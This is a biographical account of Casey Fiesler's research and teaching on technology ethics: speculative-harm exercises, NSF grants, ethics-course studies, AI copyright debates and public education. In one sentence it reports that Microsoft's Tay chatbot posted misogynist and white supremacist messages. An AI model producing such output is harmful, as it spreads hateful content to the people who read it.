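For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 university instructors, ten of whom had used this exercise and two of whom had invented similar ones. In one group's episode, an autistic man fails an AI job interview because he does not make eye contact, and can then never get a job anywhere. In another, a medical app has replaced human diagnosis and fails to recognise a pandemic. The instructors said students enjoyed the exercise, and one who taught machine learning liked being able to raise ethics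 without lecturing about it.

These instructors had chosen the exercise and agreed to talk about it, and nobody measured whether their students got better at foreseeing harm. Klassen and Fiesler doubted that a single session would have a deep or lasting effect.

Morgan Ames, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that people rely heavily on their own experience when they speculate. In her earlier work as a designer, colleagues who had to imagine a user almost always imagined a white, middle-class one. The interviews gave some support to her warning, since gender came up several times in the episodes that instructors described but race never did, and most instructors said they had few students of colour. Another instructor, Neil Ernst, noted that some students come from places where the police already use the facial recognition that their classmates are inventing. *The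 Black Mirror Writer's Room*, a student handout from George Mason University, gives students examples from outside their own lives by starting with links to news stories about harm to particular groups, including one about a Black man whose passport photo a facial recognition system rejected.

### The CAREER award

Fiesler won a CAREER award to develop these ideas. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives these grants to early-career faculty for projects that combine research and teaching. Her project, "Scaffolding Ethical Speculation in Technology Design" (award 2046245), began in September 2021 and was due to end in August 2026.

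The CAREER project had four phases. In the first two, Fiesler and her students would look for patterns in past technology controversies and speculate about future harms, especially to marginalised groups. In the other two, she would teach students to speculate in groups as they designed technology, and work with them to build and test a toolkit that helps designers anticipate problems before release. She also promised to classify past controversies and possible future harms, and to study how different groups perceive harm.

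The University of Colorado Boulder gave the amount of the CAREER award as $549,513. Fiesler's January 2024 CV lists $95,201, but this is probably a copying mistake, because the CV gives the same figure for a grant on how people move between social media platforms.

The CV dates from nearly halfway through the award and lists 16 talks and one publication under it. The publication, the Black Mirror study, dealt with an exercise from 2018 and was also funded by the Responsible Computer Science Challenge. She had planned the toolkit for the later phases, and the CV is too early to show whether she finished it or whether NSF extended the grant.

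### Ignorance or incentives

The project depends on Fiesler's view, stated in the 2021 interview, that many ethical problems in technology are unintentional and that people often care about ethics but don't see the potential harm. If she is right, practice at foreseeing harm should help.

Some AI researchers seem to find this difficult. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, some said in an outside survey that they did not feel qualified to do so. Many harms are not hard to predict, though nobody can foresee everything. People had harassed each other on earlier communication tools, so someone at Zoom could have guessed that they would do it on video calls.

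In other cases better foresight would not have helped, because people foresaw the problem and the company went ahead anyway. Fiesler's *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?* quotes an internal email, reported by *The New York Times*, in which a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. A 2026 essay in *Design Observer* argues that companies hire researchers to identify ethical risks, then often treat them as obstacles when their findings slow a release.

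Asked in 2021 whether companies had any reason to consider ethics from the start, Fiesler said she would like to think that many want to do the right thing. For the rest, she said, "there's always the threat of bad PR!" She also hoped that companies with a poor ethical reputation would lose good job candidates.

Bad publicity can punish companies only for harms that journalists notice. Fiesler acknowledged that the media miss some, which was one reason she wanted to work directly with groups that get little coverage. Even so, her answer on incentives is weak. Ethical speculation probably helps most when students, researchers or small teams have never thought about a harm, and least when a large company has decided to accept one. It could still make that decision harder to excuse. In 2023 Fiesler wrote that developers could no longer just cite "unintended consequences". That excuse would be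 even weaker if a colleague had predicted the consequences in writing.

### Do ethics courses make a difference?

Educators had little reliable evidence on whether this teaching worked. *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, a review that Fiesler wrote with Brown, Xie and colleagues, found that studies seldom used properly tested questionnaires to measure the results. In *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson designed such a questionnaire, which Fiesler helped them test.

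Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed two groups of US computing students and professionals, 474 people and then 464. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements, and the second group also said whether they had ever completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. The table shows how strongly having completed a course was associated with each attitude, adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. Zero means no association.

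| Attitude | Association with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to deal with ethical issues | 0.30 |
| Belief that colleagues and workplaces respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve problems | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics as part of a programmer's training | 0.11 |
| Valuing the perspectives of marginalised groups | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

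The first two results are encouraging, because people who had acted on an ethical problem at work also scored higher on both attitudes. The third is awkward for ethics teachers, because people who had taken a course were more inclined to agree with statements such as "With enough resources, computing technologies can solve any problem". Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may be teaching students to treat ethical problems as technical puzzles. General optimism might explain part of it, since the people who believed most in technology also tended to believe that workplaces listen. That second belief is useful only if it is true, and employees who hold it may be disappointed.

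The study cannot show that the courses caused any of these differences. People who already felt confident about ethics may have been more likely to take one, and all the answers were self-reported. The researchers also asked only about dedicated courses, so the results offer little evidence about Fiesler's own remedy. Someone whose only ethics teaching was the college admissions assignment in a programming class would presumably have answered "no".

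## Generative AI, a cancelled grant and public teaching, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Fiesler had been speaking in public about AI for more than five years. In March 2017, a year before her first "Data is People" talk, she was on a panel called "AI & Civil Rights" at the University of Colorado's law school. The talks that Fiesler lists on her CV and website show how gradually AI became her main subject:

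| Date | Title | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | "Remix This Talk: The Role of Copyright in Creative Production" | Library and information science school |
| March 2018 | "Data is People: Ethical Considerations in Data Collection and Use" | Data analytics institute |
| March 2021 | "Ethical Debt and the Technical Imagination" | Workshop on virtual reality and robots |
| October 2021 | "Data Is People: Unintended Consequences in AI and Data Science" | Bloomberg |
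| October 2023 | "When Data is People", on ethics and ownership in research and AI | Data librarians |
| June 2025 | "Scraping the Surface: Ownership and Ethics for AI Uses of Public Data" | Workshop on generative AI in creative work |

She often added AI to a talk she was already giving. The last two talks are about ownership, so they also relate to her earliest research, on copyright law.

Talk titles are rough evidence, because speakers choose them to suit the audience, but her research moved in a similar direction. She co-wrote a 2019 article on teaching ethics in machine learning courses and a 2021 paper on what users think about fairness in recommender systems, the software that decides which songs or products to show people. Jessie Smith, whom she supervised with her colleague Robin Burke, wrote a doctoral dissertation on measuring that fairness. In May 2021, Fiesler began a $297,712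 NSF project to add cybersecurity to AI courses.

A month before ChatGPT appeared, Fiesler gave the first talk in the law school's AI ethics series. In her slides, she traced the problem of unintended consequences to a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (Fiesler, 2022).

### Ethical debt and the pause letter

In April 2023 Fiesler wrote an article for The Conversation that applied ethical debt, her term for the consequences of leaving harms to be dealt with later, to the new chatbots. She thought Google and Microsoft had both rushed to release theirs within months of ChatGPT. Google's chatbot gave a wrong answer in a company demonstration, and Google's share price fell. Microsoft had particular reason to be careful, because in 2016 it had shut down an earlier chatbot, Tay, almost immediately after Tay began posting misogynist and white supremacist messages.

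Fiesler expected the companies to say nobody could have foreseen the harm. She accepted that AI is harder to predict than most technology, since part of its purpose is to produce results nobody specified in advance. But many of the harms were already familiar. Researchers had found racial bias in commercial facial analysis systems and in a medical risk-prediction algorithm that affected about 200 million Americans. These researchers worked outside the companies and found the problems only after release. Fiesler saw little chance of that changing while companies kept firing their ethicists.

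A month earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned that AI might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Fiesler sided with critics who said this focus on hypothetical risks ignored harms that were already happening. But she also wanted AI development to slow down, and believed few AI ethicists would disagree. She wrote that the speculation she taught was about consequences that might be very near, not "far-off robot wars".

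Someone who fears losing control of AI could reply with Fiesler's own argument. If ethical debt is dangerous because people notice a harm only after it has happened, then thinking ahead matters most for harms that nobody could undo. Fiesler complained about which harms get attention, and did not argue that such a disaster was impossible. A developer can prepare for both kinds of harm.

### Copyright returns

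Fiesler returned to copyright in October 2023, when she presented "Chilling Tales" at a conference. The paper, written with Joshua Paup and C. Zacher, is about how copyright takedowns affect people who make transformative works, such as fan videos. She had come across such cases in her 2014 interviews with remixers. The paper won an honourable mention, which goes to the top 5 per cent of submissions.

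She also co-wrote *Human-Computer Interaction and U.S. Law* with Jonathan Lazar, Brian Wentz and Raja Kushalnagar. Cambridge University Press scheduled the book for the end of December 2025. She, Lazar and Kushalnagar had taught a course on legal issues at the main HCI conference in 2019.

By 2025 the biggest copyright dispute in the United States was over AI. Developers copy enormous numbers of books, pictures and web pages to train their models, usually without permission, and defend this as fair use. At a November 2025 conference that Fiesler helped organise, the law professor Pamela Samuelson counted 59 lawsuits. She explained the arguments in the event's transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). Developers say they use books only as data, for a very different purpose from the author's. Copyright owners reply that the developers copy entire works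 and that the output competes with the originals. Judges had mostly accepted the developers' argument in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but one had rejected it in a case about Westlaw, a legal database.

### Whether training is lawful and whether it is right

Fiesler, who spoke on a panel that afternoon, called herself "a very rah-rah fair use person". She said she had always found the fair use argument for training plausible but did not think it was a "slam dunk" for either side. She thought the purpose of the AI system should matter. Google copied millions of books to make them searchable, which courts allowed, but she saw a difference between using text to build a search engine and using it to create more text. She expected the courts to reach several different answers.

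She treated the ethics as separate from the law. Fair use is "just a law", she said, and "has never been about ethics, really". In her view, people are angry mainly because companies use their work to build a technology that could replace them. They worry about labour, autonomy and dignity, which copyright law was not designed to protect. A court could rule that training is lawful without addressing these concerns.

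Fan writers depend on fair use, but many of them object when AI companies rely on it. Fiesler attributed this to fan norms against selling fan works and in favour of giving credit, both of which she said generative AI destroys, so fans could consider a company's conduct wrong even if it won in court.

She also described a draft paper by Mel Stanfill, a fan studies scholar who had surveyed 2,600 makers of fan works. Of these, 85 per cent felt somewhat or extremely negative about generative AI. They minded captioning and translation much less than the generation of images and text. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, but a general dislike of AI would not easily explain why they objected to some uses much more than others.

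Fiesler had just done a survey of her own about training on ordinary online material, such as Instagram photographs, blog posts and fan fiction. More people thought of this material as labour or research data than as property. She had not yet written up the results, but she suggested that each view leads to a different remedy:

- If the material is property, companies should license it. This might work for book authors but would not help someone who posts photographs on Instagram.
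- If it is labour, companies should pay for it, perhaps under a compulsory licence, which lets them use the material without asking but makes them pay.
- If it is private information or research data, they should get consent or let people opt out.

Fiesler loved the idea of an opt-out but thought it was "too late", and she could not say how one would work now. A podcaster in the audience showed why people might want one. ChatGPT had written a script for the podcast that included the host's name, opening tagline and joke structure. The podcaster thought this might be lawful as parody and asked what a better rule would look like. Fiesler said she was struggling with that question.

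Aram Sinnreich, a media scholar and musician on the same panel, disagreed with much of this. He was convinced that training is fair use because it amounts to running statistics on published books. He had argued with his literary agent, who was angry that technology companies were taking her work to replace her, the same reason Fiesler gave. Sinnreich told her that nobody would replace her with AI. When he asked what the harm was, she could only say that it was wrong for the companies to do this to artists without permission. He concluded that the opposition to AI was based on "vibes" rather than evidence. He also thought that mergers in the creative industries had already done most of the damage people feared from AI.

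Sinnreich had a point about the evidence, since Fiesler had shown how people felt, not how many had lost work. But his assurance to his agent holds only while readers prefer her books to what AI can write. People can also object to the use of their work without permission before anyone has measured a loss, as many of the Twitter users in Fiesler's 2018 survey did.

Another panellist, the legal scholar Xiyin Tang, gave a reason to think copyright matters more to workers than Fiesler suggested. Tang had interviewed many of the writers who went on strike against the Hollywood studios in 2023. Because US law does not give copyright to purely AI-generated work, the studios needed human writers on a script to own its copyright, and this helped the writers win protections on credit and pay.

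Fiesler compared the lawsuits to a fight between two Goliaths and hoped they would not trample David. If courts decide that training is not fair use, she wants them to base the decision on its commercial nature or its harm to the market, which would leave non-commercial fan works alone. If they decide it is, she hopes people will find other ways to address the ethical objections.

### The AI literacy grant

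On 18 April 2025, Fiesler learned that NSF had terminated one of her three grants. It funded "AI for All: Engaging the Public with Collaborative Student-Led AI Education", a project she had begun in September 2024 to improve AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of AI systems to use them and judge claims about them. The grant was worth about $268,000, according to In The NoCo, a Colorado public radio podcast, and had more than a year left.

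News organisations gave different descriptions of the project. A photo caption in KUNC's *A CU professor got a grant to teach kids about artificial intelligence* (2025) described it as a programme to teach schoolchildren about AI misinformation. According to The Hechinger Report, college students would make educational content about AI for social media, and the researchers would test whether it improved people's AI literacy and ability to detect misinformation. The Hechinger Report's description is probably more accurate, because it fits the phrases "Student-Led" and "Engaging the Public" in the project's title. The intended audience may still have included young people, since In The NoCo said the content was for them.

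Fiesler told *The New York Times* that the cancelled grant was "the one that I thought was totally safe." NSF gave her no explanation, but she guessed that the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract had something to do with the cancellation (Miller and Zimmer, 2025, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*).

Her guess fits NSF's public announcement that day that it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and those on misinformation. It said research on misinformation could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens". It also told researchers they could not appeal, although they can normally dispute its funding decisions. NSF cancelled more than 400 grants in this first round, and AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) put the total at over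 1,700 by late May.

The speech argument applies poorly to Fiesler's project, because students who make a video about how chatbots get facts wrong do not stop anyone from speaking. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* also pointed out that AI literacy, the project's main aim, was a priority of the Trump administration's education department. On 23 April, five days after the termination, the president issued an executive order on AI education. Three days later, Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania lost a grant for a curriculum in which students would learn about generative AI by building and auditing models.

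NSF reversed some of its decisions. Crease (2025) wrote in *Robert P Crease*, a column for *Physics World*, that the agency had terminated and then reinstated his grant to study how laboratories get on with the communities around them. Fiesler's grant seems not to have been reinstated. She recorded the project's start and termination in *News Archive*, and she mentions no reinstatement in her later news entries, which run to late November 2025.

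### TikTok and the AI ethics syllabus

Fiesler was already making the kind of content her students would have made. She posts short educational videos on TikTok as @professorcasey and lists related books and papers on a page for viewers, including Mar Hicks's history of how Britain pushed women out of computing. In December 2023 she made an illustrated YouTube video of her poem "'Twas the AI Bias Before Christmas". When the first Mickey Mouse cartoon came out of copyright a few weeks later, she made another video to explain the public domain.

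On 4 August 2025 Fiesler launched an online AI ethics syllabus for teachers and people learning on their own. She assembled it mainly from short videos on AI ethics and policy that she had already posted. Users can watch a single video or follow a topic through several. The cancelled project could have helped to show whether people learn much from short videos about AI.

She also comments on AI for journalists and general readers, often drawing on her research on online communities. In a May 2024 article for The Conversation, she discussed chatbots that join online groups where people go to talk to other people. In 2025, NPR interviewed her about "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content) on YouTube. That year, *MIT Technology Review* also quoted her in an article about people who grieved when OpenAI updated a model.

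In February 2026 she wrote about TikTok, whose updated privacy policy and terms of service had alarmed users after the app's sale. She saw the reaction as a sign of growing public distrust of big technology companies, according to CU Boulder's *Fears about TikTok policy changes point to deeper problem in tech industry*. Her 2016 finding that people often misunderstood terms of service helps to explain why such alarm spreads. Users who first read a policy when it changes can easily mistake an old clause for a new one, and those who already distrust the company will probably assume the worst.

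### Recognition and present post

The organisation Women in AI Ethics included Fiesler in its list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics in 2022. The following year she became a visiting fellow at the IBM-Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab. In October 2023 the White House invited her to watch President Biden sign his executive order on AI. In 2024 a paper led by Smith won a best paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics. The paper was about designing measures of fairness with the people whose work a system recommends.

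On 15 April 2025, three days before NSF terminated her grant, Fiesler announced that she had become the William R. Payden Endowed Professor. It was the first endowed professorship at CU Boulder's College of Media, Communication and Information. The university lists her as an associate professor, and as associate chair of graduate studies in information science. Her university profile mentions coverage of her work in *The New York Times* and *Teen Vogue*, but describes her as "particularly proud of her TikToks".
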